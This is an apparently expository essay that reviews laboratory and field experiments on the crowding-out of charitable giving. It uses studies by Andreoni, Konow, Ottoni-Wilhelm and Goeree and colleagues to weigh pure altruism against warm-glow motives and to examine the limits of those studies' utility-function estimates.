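Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues have collected the estimates of crowd-out from later experiments, which vary widely. Chan, Godby, Mestelman and Muller repeated Andreoni's experiment in 2002 and got two estimates. One was complete crowd-out and the other was close to Andreoni's, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann found complete crowd-out in 2004, so they could not reject pure altruism. In 2012 Gronberg and colleagues found crowd-out of 90 per cent and still rejected pure altruism. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) found either zero or complete crowd-out in a dictator game, depending on how they described the tax.

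The results from experiments using Andreoni's game conflict less than they seem to. He had 36 players in each of his main groups, and their choices varied enough that a 95 per cent confidence interval around his estimate of crowd-out runs from roughly 55 to 88 per cent. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the players as independent when they were responding to one another. These experiments make complete crowd-out unlikely as a general rule, but they don't show whether players in this game fail to offset a third of the tax or only a tenth.

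These experiments all test an exact prediction of pure altruism, so any shortfall from that prediction counts against pure altruism and seems to favour warm glow. Konow wanted to test an exact prediction of pure warm glow instead. His dictators always had $10, while the recipient, a fellow student, started with either nothing or $4. The $4 cost the dictators nothing, so the experiment measured unfunded crowd-out, which should be zero under pure warm glow.

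Among those who gave, the average gift fell from $4.31 when the recipient had nothing to $3.61 when the recipient had $4, an unfunded crowd-out of about 18 per cent. The evidence is somewhat fragile, since the difference in averages was not significant (p = 0.12), although a test based on ranks was (p = 0.05). Konow then left out six dictators who said they wanted to divide the money equally but plainly hadn't allowed for the recipient's $4. Without them, the fall was about a dollar and all his tests were significant. He had a good reason for excluding them, but five of the six had given $4 or $5, so excluding them was bound to make the fall larger.

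Unfunded crowd-out was 18 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Bolton and Katok's tax. Impure altruism predicts this difference, because a tax also makes the giver poorer. Konow cautions, however, that the two experiments used different students and procedures, and he offers another account of why gifts fell. The most common positive gift was $5 when the recipient had nothing and $3 when the recipient had $4, and both divide the total equally. People who follow this rule cut their gifts by the full amount of a tax but by only half of a subsidy. Konow therefore replaces general concern for the recipient with a belief about the right gift in each situation. He keeps a separate term for the act of giving, because without it his model would predict complete crowd-out in the taxed version.

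### Why field estimates are usually lower

Studies of actual donations mostly find less crowd-out than laboratory experiments do. Kingma (1989) estimated it at about 13 per cent for gifts to American public radio. Korenok and colleagues list eight later studies with estimates between zero and 30 per cent. Payne (1998) is an exception, with an average of about 50 per cent across a wider set of non-profit organisations.

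Payne's figure is higher partly because she corrected for a bias that arises because governments and private donors can respond to the same needs. After a flood, for instance, both send more money to relief charities. Grants and gifts then rise together, even if each donor would have given more without the grant. A study that ignores this will underestimate crowd-out, and may even find that grants increase giving.

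Donors may also not react to a government grant because they don't know about it, whereas laboratory subjects are shown the amount. Donors who do hear of a grant may take it as a sign that the charity is well run or that the need is serious, which could offset the wish to give less. Andreoni pointed out that his experiment also removed sympathy for a cause, pressure from friends and political commitment, any of which might keep real gifts steady.

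The studies also differ in who pays. In Andreoni's and Bolton and Katok's experiments, every extra dollar for the recipient came from the person deciding how much to give. A grant to a radio station costs any one listener almost nothing in tax, so an estimate like Kingma's is closer to unfunded crowd-out. That makes Konow's 18 per cent a fairer comparison than 71.5 per cent. It is not far from Kingma's 13, but the settings are very different, so the similarity should be given little weight. The size of the charity probably matters too, since Ribar and Wilhelm's result implies that donors respond less to others' gifts when those gifts are already large.

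As Konow notes, Andreoni and Payne found in 2003 that private charities reduce their fundraising when they receive government grants. If a charity sends out fewer appeals, it will receive fewer gifts, including from people who never heard of the grant and are as willing to give as before. Laboratory experiments have no fundraisers, so they leave this effect out.

Reduced fundraising raises field estimates of crowd-out, so it cannot explain why they are lower. If gifts fall partly because the charity chose to fundraise less, donors react less to the grant itself than the estimate suggests. Even complete crowd-out in the field would not show that donors are pure altruists, because a charity that stopped asking for gifts could produce the same figure.

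### Choosing a recipient and a number of decisions

When the recipient is a fellow student, the experimenter controls everything the recipient gets during the session, as the theory requires. But a student may be no needier than the giver, and an equal split is then such an obvious choice that it dominates the results. Konow's dictators gave students an average of $2.38 out of $10. Another group, who chose between two charities for poor children, gave an average of $5.53, and the most common gift was the whole $10. Hardly any of them had heard of either charity, so familiarity does not explain the difference.

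Participants also cared about what their money did. Half the forms included a statement that a matching grant would add three dollars to every dollar given to Childreach, one of the charities. Childreach was chosen by 60 per cent of people with the matching grant and 36 per cent without it. The grant would not have affected the choice of someone who cared only about the size of her own gift.

A charity therefore gives people a better reason to be altruistic, but the experimenter usually does not control its budget or what other donors give. A few extra dollars from the experimenter make no visible difference to a large organisation, so even people who care about its work may not change their own gifts in response.

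Experimenters must also choose whether to ask each person once or many times. Bolton and Katok asked each dictator about only one split, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. But gifts in such games cluster at zero and at the equal split, which makes averages unreliable in small samples. Simulations they ran before the experiment suggested that about 25 dictators per split would be too few to reject a false hypothesis, and they aimed for 46. Experimenters also cannot tell from a single answer how any particular person would respond to a tax.

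Korenok and colleagues instead had each of 119 dictators make 18 decisions, varying how much money the dictator and recipient started with and how much it cost to pass on a dollar. They then tested whether a single utility function could account for all of a person's choices. A function of only the two final payoffs, as under pure altruism, could do so for 40 per cent of the dictators. Adding the size of the gift to the function raised the share to 66 per cent.

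Impure altruism will always fit at least as many people as pure altruism because it is more flexible, but it does not fit every pattern of choices. When the researchers simulated people choosing at random, about 95 per cent failed the test for it. Thirty of the real dictators kept everything every time, which fits both theories and doesn't help explain why people give. Of the other 89, pure altruism fits 18 and impure altruism fits 48, including those 18, so 41 fit neither.

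These results also change the interpretation of Andreoni and Miller's finding that generosity is consistent. Only 10 per cent of their participants ever made choices that conflicted with a stable ranking of final payoffs, but the recipients always started with nothing. Because nobody else had given to the recipients, crowd-out could not appear, and pure and impure altruists were hard to tell apart.

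Asking each person to make many decisions also has a drawback. Korenok and colleagues' dictators made all 18 choices together, and people who see similar questions side by side may try to answer them consistently or treat them as a puzzle. One check is whether their answers predict what other people do when facing a single choice. The researchers used each dictator's estimated preferences to predict that the average gift in Bolton and Katok's experiment would fall by $1.17 after the $3 tax. The actual fall was smaller, at 86 cents, but much closer to this prediction than to the $3 fall that complete crowd-out would produce.

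## Measuring crowd-out at two levels to estimate both motives

In the one-dollar tax example, the impure altruist and the woman with pure warm glow both had crowd-out of about 80 per cent. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues use the same Cobb-Douglas function to show how much donors with that crowd-out can differ. The four donors below each have $40, and the function gives their gifts and their crowd-out at a higher level of giving by others.

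| α | β | Gift when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | $4.74 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $16.43 | 80% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $26.74 | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | 80% | 80% |

The donor in the top row gives altruism 27 times the weight of warm glow, and the one in the bottom row doesn't care about the charity's total. Infinitely many other pairs of weights would also produce 80 per cent.

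The four gifts differ, so if the function is exactly right, one average gift and one crowd-out figure are enough to work out both weights. But that is a strong assumption to make about a function chosen for convenience. Measuring crowd-out again when others give more also distinguishes the four donors, and it tests the model, which predicts that crowd-out will fall when it might not.

Impure altruism with separable utility predicts that crowd-out falls as others give more. But under pure altruism crowd-out stays complete, and under pure warm glow a tax has the same effect on a person's gift however much others give.

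### One child for each donor

To run the test, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues needed a real cause whose whole budget they controlled. They created one with the American Red Cross in southwestern Pennsylvania, where an average of one family a day had a severe fire. The Red Cross gave these families temporary shelter, clothes, toiletries and a meal, but had no money for anything to comfort the children. The researchers arranged for volunteers to give the children books at the scene, which the volunteers could also use to get them talking about what had happened.

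The participants were 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, each paired with a different child aged one to twelve whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. Only the student's gift and a fixed sum from a research foundation paid for that child's books. The instructions told students that nobody else would give the child books and that their decision alone would determine how much was spent.

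Each student made six decisions on paper, in one of six random orders, and a draw at the end determined which decision counted. The average gifts for the first four budgets come from the 2014 working paper by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues. The averages for the last two can be calculated, to within a few cents, from the differences between budgets that the paper reports.

| Budget | Foundation gives | Student has | Social income | Average gift | Average total for the child |
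|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $40 | $44 | $24.84 | $28.84 |
| 2 | $10 | $40 | $50 | $21.56 | $31.56 |
| 3 | $28 | $40 | $68 | $17.01 | $45.01 |
| 4 | $34 | $40 | $74 | $14.84 | $48.84 |
| 5 | $4 | $46 | $50 | $27.20 | $31.20 |
| 6 | $28 | $46 | $74 | $19.47 | $47.47 |

When the foundation's gift is low, going from budget 5 to budget 2 is like taxing the student $6 and giving the money to the child. Going from budget 6 to budget 4 does the same when the gift is high. Going from budget 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, raises the foundation's gift by $6 without taking money from the student, so these comparisons measure unfunded crowd-out. Comparing budget 1 with 5, and 3 with 6, shows how much more students give when they have $6 more.

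### How gifts responded

Students gave $20.82 on average, nearly half of what they had. One never gave anything and five gave everything every time.

When the foundation's gift was low, moving $6 from the student to the child raised the child's total by only 36 cents. Crowd-out was 94 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from complete crowd-out (p = 0.255). The same transfer raised the total by $1.38 when the foundation's gift was high. Crowd-out was 77 per cent in that case, and the researchers could reject complete crowd-out (p = 0.002). They point out that if they had run only the low comparison, they would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

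These figures need correcting because students gave nothing or everything in about one decision in eight, and so could not always adjust their gifts freely. After the correction, crowd-out was 97 per cent at the low level and 82 per cent at the high level. The researchers could still reject complete crowd-out only at the high level (p = 0.034).

The new prediction, however, is about the difference between the two levels. When the researchers analysed all four budgets together, crowd-out fell by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 12. A one-sided test of the hypothesis that it had not fallen gave p = 0.07, and a two-sided test would give about 0.13. Another way of handling the limits, reported in the working paper, gives a fall of 19 points and p = 0.044. The fall is in the direction the model predicts, but 85 students were too few to establish it firmly.

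Unfunded crowd-out provides somewhat better evidence. It fell from 55 per cent at the low level to 36 per cent at the high level. After correcting for people at the limits, the fall was 22 percentage points (p = 0.013). Pure warm glow predicts no crowd-out at either level, a prediction the researchers decisively rejected.

A pure altruist's unfunded crowd-out is 1 − q1, where q1 is the share of any extra income she gives away. Her crowd-out could therefore also fall if q1 rose when the foundation gave more. But students gave about 40 cents of each extra dollar at the low level of foundation giving and 41 cents at the high level. When the researchers left out 15 students who might have been pure altruists with a rising q1, the fall among the other 70 was smaller, at 12 points (p = 0.062).

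The average gifts in between are harder to reconcile with the model. As the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, students cut their own gifts by 55 cents per dollar. They cut them by only 25 cents per dollar between $10 and $28, and by 36 cents between $28 and $34. If unfunded crowd-out falls steadily, the 25-cent figure should lie between the other two. This may be chance, or students may have noticed that the foundation was giving more but paid less attention to how much more. Both of the researchers' tests compare steps of $6, so this habit would not by itself create the fall they found. It would, however, make any smooth utility function a poor description of how these students decided.

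### The estimated weights

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated the pair of weights that best fits all six budgets, treating the 85 students as having the same tastes. The altruism weight, α, was 0.594 and the warm-glow weight, β, was 0.021. The warm-glow weight is small but distinguishable from zero (p = 0.022), and makes up 3.4 per cent of the two weights combined. With these weights, the function predicts a gift of $23.12 under budget 1. If α were zero and β stayed the same, the predicted gift would be 84 cents.

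Estimating the weights separately for each student gives a more varied picture:

- Pure altruism fitted 37 students, or 43.5 per cent of the 85.
- Impure altruism fitted 33, or 38.8 per cent. Most of them put more weight on altruism than on warm glow.
- Pure warm glow fitted eight, or about 9 per cent.
- The researchers could not estimate weights for the other seven, who gave nothing or everything (or close to it) in every decision.

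The students with pure warm glow were not less generous. They gave $21.54 on average, compared with $20.43 for the pure altruists.

Warm glow's share of a student's two weights had a median of 0.026 and a mean of 0.211. The median is close to zero because 37 of the 78 students with estimates had a share of exactly zero. The mean is much higher because some students had large shares. Eight had a share of one, and they account for about half of the mean. So the typical student in this experiment gave almost entirely because of what the child would get, while a small minority did not respond to that at all.

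This also affects the share of giving attributed to warm glow. The working paper puts it at 4 to 7 per cent of predicted gifts, depending on the budget, when it uses the single pair of weights, and at 22 to 33 per cent when it uses each student's own weights. The single pair better predicted how average gifts would change between budgets, which is what a government planning a grant would want to know. The individual weights are better for predicting what a particular person will do.

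Six answers are few for estimating two weights, and the researchers did not allow either weight to be negative. If a student had a slight taste for warm glow but her answers happened to imply a β below zero, they would set it to zero and classify her as a pure altruist. Some of the 37 may therefore be impure altruists whose warm glow was too weak to detect.

### Problems with the assumed function

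The weights also depend on the Cobb-Douglas function, which does not fit the students' choices very well. It implies that a pure altruist wants the child's total to be a fixed share of her social income, so she should give away the same share of any extra dollar. Under budget 1, students brought the total to about 66 per cent of social income but gave away only 40 per cent of extra income. No value of α can match both figures. The estimated weights are a compromise, and they predict that a student with $6 more would give $3.69 more, whereas the actual increase was about $2.40. They also predict that crowd-out would fall only from 98 to 90 per cent between the two levels, about half the fall the students showed.

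Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, show how much assuming the wrong utility function can bias estimates of altruism. They simulated the choices of dictators with a known altruism weight, letting the value of an extra dollar decline at different speeds for the dictator and the recipient. They then estimated the weight from those choices while assuming, as most researchers do, that the two speeds were the same. When the dictator's dollars lost value much faster than the recipient's, the estimated weight was 47.5 per cent too high, because the method mistook having little use for another dollar for altruism. In an example where the dictator's dollars lost value more slowly, the estimate was 29.2 per cent too low.

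Their model has no separate term for warm glow, so these percentages do not apply to the Pittsburgh experiment. But the Cobb-Douglas function makes a similar assumption, since all three of its terms are logarithms. This assumption may not suit warm glow, as Gauriot and colleagues note, because a first donation may produce most of the good feeling, with later ones adding little. *The Shape of Warm Glow* (Carpenter, 2018) estimated the shape from a real fundraiser. Among people who said warm glow was their main reason for donating, it increased with the size of the gift, but at a diminishing rate. Many functions besides the logarithm have that general shape, and they could lead to different weights.

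The claim that altruism weighs almost thirty times as much as warm glow is therefore much less secure than the raw result that a $6 transfer raised the child's total by 36 cents in one case and $1.38 in the other. That result shows that most students cared a good deal about what the child ended up with, whatever utility function one assumes.

### Does a child with one donor favour altruism?

The set-up may have encouraged that concern. Most charities have many donors, and few can tell a donor that a particular child will go without unless that donor gives, as these students were told. Some may have given to avoid feeling guilty about leaving a child with $4 worth of books. That guilt would ease as the foundation gave more, so the estimates would count it as altruism. But guilt about not giving away a certain share of one's income does not depend on what the child gets, so the estimates would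 count it as warm glow.

The experiment also removed some satisfactions of ordinary giving. It was double-blind, and anyone who wanted an acknowledgement from the Red Cross had to give up their anonymity. If people enjoy being thanked or admired for their gifts, the warm-glow weight for everyday donations could be larger than 0.021.

Another feature works in the opposite direction. Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives* that participants may have read the foundation's gift as a hint about how much one ought to give. Those who did would have had a reason to give more when the foundation gave more, which would lower the measured crowd-out and make warm glow look stronger than it was.

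Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues argue that studying a charity consisting of one donor and one foundation does not automatically produce a high α. The worry arises because theory predicts that altruism matters less for the next dollar when a charity already has a lot of money, so a low total might make altruism look important. They reply that this prediction concerns motives at the margin, which change with the charity's total. Their method instead estimates the weights, which stay the same however much others give, from how crowd-out changes between the two levels.

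For the same students, Andreoni's altruism coefficient, which describes motives at the margin, was about 0.9 when the foundation gave $4 and about 0.64 when it gave $28. The model explains this drop without any change in the students' tastes.

The researchers also calculate that, for a donor with $40 and the estimated weights, warm glow is the only motive left for giving another dollar once others have given more than $61.71 towards the child's books. But putting the published weights back into the function still gives unfunded crowd-out of about 14 per cent at $61.71, and between 3 and 4 per cent when others give $100, so altruism fades gradually. Even so, a fairly small sum from others is enough to make altruism hard to detect in someone whose weight on it (α) is almost thirty times her weight on warm glow (β).

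Their reply deals with the arithmetic of small charities, but it does not rule out that being a child's only donor changes a donor's tastes. A student might care intensely about books for one child who depends on her, and much less about the same books when a charity with a million supporters asks her to help pay for them. Her α would then differ between the two cases, and an experiment that included only the first could not reveal the difference.

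### Other causes and later estimates

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their estimates to be a better guide to other humanitarian causes than to gifts such as those to a donor's old university, and they do not claim that altruism is this strong everywhere. Their caution seems right. Korenok and colleagues used fellow students as recipients and found that pure altruism fitted a much smaller share of givers, though the two studies classified people differently.

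The researchers suggest that differences in giving by others may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed so widely about crowd-out. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bolton and Katok's recipients started with only $2. Based on the Pittsburgh results, one would expect nearly complete crowd-out at that level, yet gifts fell by much less than the tax. The recipient's need and the wording of the task probably matter at least as much.

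Unfortunately, no one seems to have directly replicated the two-level test, whose result had a p-value of 0.07. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can at least re-estimate the weights with different functions. A new experiment could also add a third level of giving by others, well above $34. Predicted crowd-out is much further from complete at that level, so a sample of the same size would be more likely to detect the fall in crowd-out.

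In the closest later work, Chan and colleagues used the same utility function but a different task, in which online participants gave to large, well-known charities such as Oxfam. They could estimate weights for about half of their sample. Of those participants, 12 per cent had pure altruism and 27 per cent had pure warm glow, compared with 47 and about 10 per cent for the Pittsburgh students. They warn that the procedures differ too much for an exact comparison.

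## Varying the giver's cost and the group's benefit separately

Crowd-out experiments change how much other people give, while other experiments change what a gift costs the giver and how much it benefits the group.

In an ordinary public goods game, the giver's cost and the group's benefit change together. In the earlier example with four players, contributing a token costs the giver 50 cents and brings the other three $1.50 in total. If the experimenter raises the payment to each player from 50 to 75 cents, the giver's cost falls to 25 cents and the others' gain rises to $2.25. People contribute more when the payment goes up, but they could be responding to either change. To separate the two, the experimenter can pay the contributor one amount, called the internal return, and each of the others a different amount, called the external return.

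Someone with pure warm glow gives more when giving gets cheaper, but the external return and the size of the group make no difference to her. An altruist responds to all three. In the simplest version of the model, a player contributes a token if

net cost < α × external return × number of others + β

Here α is how much the giver would pay for another person to gain a dollar, and β is the value she places on the act of contributing a token. These weights are not shares of a Cobb-Douglas function, so they cannot be compared with the Pittsburgh estimates.

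This procedure can test only whether people respond to the effect of a gift, not whether they care who does the helping. A woman who takes pride in how much she personally does for the group will give more when the external return rises. In this game the effect of her token does not depend on what others contribute, so she makes the same choices as an altruist.

### A new token value every round

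Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, varied the giver's cost by changing what a kept token was worth. At the start of each round, every player learned her own token value, r, which was equally likely to be any whole number of points from 1 to 20. A token in the pool paid V points to each of the four group members, including the contributor. For each token, a contributor therefore gave up r − V points, and the other three members gained 3V in total.

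An earlier version of the paper, Palfrey and Prisbrey's *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), describes the sessions. Sixteen people at a time played four sequences of ten rounds at the California Institute of Technology, with new groups for each sequence. V was 3, 6, 10 or 15 and stayed the same for at least two sequences. Players had either one token or nine in each round.

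When r is below V, even a selfish player should contribute, and players failed to do so in only 4 per cent of such decisions. When V is 3 and r is above 12, a contribution costs the giver more than the whole group receives from it. Experienced players contributed in only one of 129 such decisions. The single rule that best described everyone's choices was to contribute when r was no more than 1.1 times V, which is close to the selfish cutoff of V.

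To estimate motives, the researchers used a probit model, which adds a normally distributed random term to each decision. The probability of contributing then falls gradually as r rises, instead of dropping from one to zero at a threshold. The value of r at which the probability reaches one half measures generosity, and the steepness of the fall measures how erratic people's decisions are. In the 1997 article, they found significant warm glow, which was small on average and varied between people, but no significant altruism. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) reports that the act of contributing a token was worth an average of 2.2 points to a player, or 1.6 points to an experienced player.

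### Ten decisions on one handout

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, came to the opposite conclusion. They gave 32 students 25 tokens for each of ten decisions. A kept token was always worth 5 cents. The internal return was 2 or 4 cents, so contributing a token cost 3 cents or 1 cent. The external return ranged from 2 to 12 cents, and groups had two or four members. Students made all ten decisions without learning what anyone else had done, and a ten-sided die determined which one counted. They contributed these average numbers of tokens:

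| Group size | Cost per token | External return 2¢ | 4¢ | 6¢ | 12¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1¢ | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1¢ | 10.7 | 10.6 | 14.3 | not tested |
| 2 | 3¢ | not tested | not tested | 7.7 | not tested |
| 4 | 3¢ | 4.9 | not tested | 10.5 | not tested |

The giver's cost had the strongest effect, but students also generally gave more when each token earned more for the others and when more people benefited. The largest exception was at an external return of 4 cents, where giving fell from 12.4 tokens in groups of two to 10.6 in groups of four. The other exceptions were small. Pure warm glow predicts no difference along any row of the table.

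The researchers modelled error with a logit rule, under which a student may contribute any number of tokens but is less likely to choose a number that gives her lower utility. An error parameter determines how strongly utility affects her choice. If it is close to zero, she nearly always picks her best option, and if it is very large, she picks at random and contributes 12.5 tokens on average.

With altruism as the only motive besides money, the estimated α was 0.10, so a typical student would pay 10 cents for someone else to gain a dollar. A model with warm glow instead of altruism fitted clearly worse. When the model included both motives, α was 0.14 (standard error 0.04) and β was −0.10 (standard error 0.10), so it showed no sign of warm glow.

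The students' giving also depended on how the total benefit was divided. When a token cost 3 cents, they gave 7.7 tokens if each token gave one person 6 cents, but only 4.9 if it gave three people 2 cents each. The same happened in the other two comparisons of this kind. A model in which the value of extra money declines as people get more of it reproduced this pattern better than the linear model did.

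Error also accounts for much of the giving these estimates predict. With α set to zero and the error parameter kept at its estimated value, the altruism-only model still predicts gifts of about 9.6 tokens at a cost of 1 cent and 5.4 at a cost of 3 cents. The students gave 11.6 and 7.7 on average. In the model, altruism explains why gifts varied with the benefit to others, but most of the tokens would have been given without it. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that some of this "error" may be motives the model leaves out.

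### Why the two studies disagree

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, suggest that the studies disagree because the cost of warm glow varied far more in Palfrey and Prisbrey's. With V at 3, their players faced costs from −2 to 17 points, whereas Goeree and colleagues used only two costs. The benefit to each of the other group members varied by similar amounts in both studies. Crumpler and Grossman think this combination may have brought out more warm glow in Palfrey and Prisbrey's study.

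They are right about the costs, but it is hard to see why a wide range of costs would favour warm glow, since an altruist responds to her own cost just as someone with warm glow does. Experiments can tell the two apart only by varying what the others gain. Much of the range is also uninformative, because nearly everyone contributes when they make money by doing so and hardly anyone does when it is very expensive.

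Anderson and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that Palfrey and Prisbrey's design could barely distinguish altruism from warm glow. They wrote before the 2002 study and were comparing Palfrey and Prisbrey's results with their own. Their analysis of older public goods games, with groups of 4, 10 and 40 people, had also found altruism (α = 0.067) but no warm glow. A player whose warm glow is worth 2.2 points contributes when r is below V + 2.2, while a player who is altruistic towards three others contributes when r is below V × (1 + 3α). The table shows the token value below which a player contributes under each rule, including a version of the altruism rule that uses Goeree and colleagues' estimate of α.

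| V | Warm glow of 2.2 points | Altruism, α = 0.067 | Altruism, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

Excluding exact ties, the warm-glow rule gives a different choice from the first altruism rule in three of the 80 possible combinations of r and V, and from the second in five. At one of these combinations, r = 4 and V = 3, Anderson and colleagues calculate that the player's choice changed her own earnings by 1.65 cents. A probit model uses every decision, so the data contain somewhat more information than this count suggests. Even so, a result that depends on such small differences is weak evidence against altruism.

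The 2002 study was better suited to detecting altruism. Its values for the others' combined gain from a token ranged from 2 to 18 cents, a ninefold difference, compared with a fivefold difference in the earlier study. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players also saw at most two values of V, many rounds apart, and their groups always had four members. Goeree and colleagues' students could see all ten situations at once and revised 18 per cent of their choices before handing them in. This layout makes differences in the benefit hard to overlook, but it may also lead people to think they should respond to those differences.

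### Mistakes that look like generosity

The selfish choice in the 2002 study was always to give nothing, so some people may have given out of confusion. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, used payment by rank to show how much difference confusion can make. He put 120 students in groups of five for ten rounds, changing the groups each round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A kept token earned the student 1 cent, and a token put in the pool earned everyone in the group half a cent.

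Forty students played this ordinary game. Another 40 received 65 to 95 cents a round, depending on how their earnings in the game ranked within their group, so contributing could only hurt them. Learning their rank might itself have made these students less kind or less confused, so the remaining 40 learned their rank but received ordinary pay.

| Condition | Tokens contributed | Choices above zero |
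|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Pay by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni counted contributions under pay by rank as confusion, and the difference between the two lower rows as kindness. The difference between the two upper rows could come from either. Averaged over the rounds, 43 per cent of the choices to contribute came from kindness, 33 per cent from confusion and 23 per cent from either. Kindness could therefore explain between 43 and 66 per cent of cooperation, and his estimate of about half is a rough midpoint.

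The split is less clear if one counts tokens instead of choices. Showing people their rank removed almost half of the tokens that students contributed in the ordinary game, and Andreoni's method cannot be used to tell whether those tokens came from kindness or confusion. Only 23 per cent of the tokens contributed in the ordinary game definitely came from kindness.

Confusion explained 81 per cent of the choices to contribute in the first round and 14 per cent in the last. The share explained by kindness rose to 60 per cent by the fifth round and then fell. Andreoni concluded that giving declines in these games partly because people who understand the incentives try to cooperate and then give up. Because confusion was so common in the first round, it may also have affected experiments like that of Goeree and colleagues, whose students had no earlier rounds to learn from. This may help explain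 why their error parameter was so large.

Paying students by rank may have confused some of them further, which would make confusion look more common than it is. One student paid this way wrote that he had contributed everything to "give others a chance", and Andreoni's method counts him as confused. Andreoni's category of kindness includes both altruism and warm glow, so the experiment shows how much giving comes from the two together but not how much comes from each.

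Palfrey and Prisbrey's method handles mistakes differently because r is sometimes below V, so players can err in either direction. In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996), they used it again with 48 economics students in Barcelona. They concluded that random variation and a few altruistic people accounted for the contributions that selfish players would not have made.

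### Reactions to what others gave

All the models so far assume that giving depends on a gift's cost and effect. Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010), in *Motives for Giving*, asked instead how players react when they learn what the rest of their group gave. They reanalysed two older experiments, one of them by Andreoni on the wording of the game, with 164 players in total. They reasoned that a pure altruist gives less after others give more, and that someone motivated only by warm glow doesn't react.

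Neither prediction held. Players who had given more than the group's average wanted to cut their next gift by about 60 per cent of the excess, while those who had given less than average did not noticeably raise theirs. Ashley and colleagues rejected pure altruism, pure warm glow and the combination of the two, and instead favoured inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than others that is usually stronger when people earn less.

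Their case against altruism assumes that the value a player places on an extra dollar for the others depends on how much they already have, which need not be true in these games. If she values each extra dollar for them equally, her best gift does not depend on what they gave, so altruism, like warm glow, predicts no reaction to their gifts. Still, neither motive explains why the people who gave most cut back. They may have disliked being behind, or hoped for cooperation and been disappointed.

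Inequality aversion performed poorly when Goeree and colleagues fitted it to their data. The estimates implied that students were willing to raise the earnings of people already ahead of them, the opposite of envy. The students never saw what others had given, so they had little chance to come to resent being taken advantage of.

### Can any utility function fit?

Every estimate of α and β assumes a particular utility function, and people may be too inconsistent for any function to describe their choices. Korenok and colleagues found, without assuming a particular function, that impure altruism could account for the choices of two-thirds of their dictators. They also varied the cost and benefit of a gift separately, by changing how much a token was worth to the dictator if kept and to the recipient if passed on.

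Korenok and colleagues could not use Andreoni and Miller's test directly. The test treats a person as buying goods at set prices, but a dictator choosing how much to pass sets her own payoff, the recipient's payoff and the size of her gift all at once. She cannot trade one for another while holding the third constant, so the three have no separate prices. Korenok and colleagues instead looked for pairs of choices that contradict each other whatever the prices.

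Suppose a dictator has 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if kept and 3 points to the recipient if passed, and the recipient starts with nothing. She passes 3 tokens, which leaves her with 37 points and the recipient with 9. In another decision, she has 17 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if kept and 1 point to the recipient if passed, and the recipient starts with 11 points. She passes 8 tokens, so she ends with 27 points and the recipient ends with 19.

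In the first decision, she passed 3 tokens. She could have passed 9, for payoffs of 31 and 27 points, which would have beaten her second choice on both payoffs and on the size of the gift. In the second decision, she could have passed 4 tokens, for payoffs of 39 and 15 points, which would have beaten her first choice on all three. Her first decision therefore implies that she prefers her first choice to her second, and her second decision implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with both payoffs and the size of the gift allows this.

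Forty-one dictators contradicted themselves in this way at least once, but most did so only slightly. To remove the contradictions, the researchers would have had to shrink the budgets of only 15 dictators (13 per cent) by more than 5 per cent. Inconsistency is therefore not a serious objection to the impure-altruism model for most people, but the test allows so many functions that it cannot measure how much weight each motive has.

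Their data also show why it can be hard to interpret how giving responds to a gift's benefit. When dictators had 40 tokens worth 1 point each to keep, and the recipient started with nothing, they passed 9.5 tokens on average if each was worth 3 points to the recipient and 8.5 if each was worth 4. Someone motivated only by warm glow would pass the same number both times. So would a pure altruist with a Cobb-Douglas utility function, because each token does more good but the recipient needs further help less, and the two effects cancel. Linear altruism predicts more giving when the benefit rises, as Goeree and colleagues observed, but altruism can't be ruled out just because giving doesn't rise.

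## Fixing what the charity receives so that a gift changes nothing

Crowd-out experiments and public goods games detect warm glow indirectly, from how gifts respond to a change in the situation. Crumpler and Grossman tested for it more directly by promising a charity a fixed sum and reducing their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. The charity therefore received the same amount whatever the participant did. This fixed-receipt design puts participants in the same position as the food-bank donor whose neighbour makes up any shortfall, so a pure altruist has no reason to give.

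### The choice a participant faces

The participants, students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota, sat at separate tables in a large dining hall. Each had a slip of paper with a five-digit code and a sheet describing ten charities, including the American Cancer Society, Oxfam America and a local shelter for battered women. Each student marked one charity to support, and the researchers would give it $10. The student also had $10 of her own, and could keep it all or give any part of it to that charity.

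A note in capital letters told the participant that the researchers would reduce their payment to the charity by whatever she passed, and that the charity would get "neither more nor less than $10". If she passed $2, she would leave with $8, and the charity would get her $2 plus $8 from the researchers. She wrote down her decision, put the sheet in a box and later collected an envelope marked with her code. A randomly chosen student monitor checked that the researchers followed the instructions and went with one of them to post the cheques.

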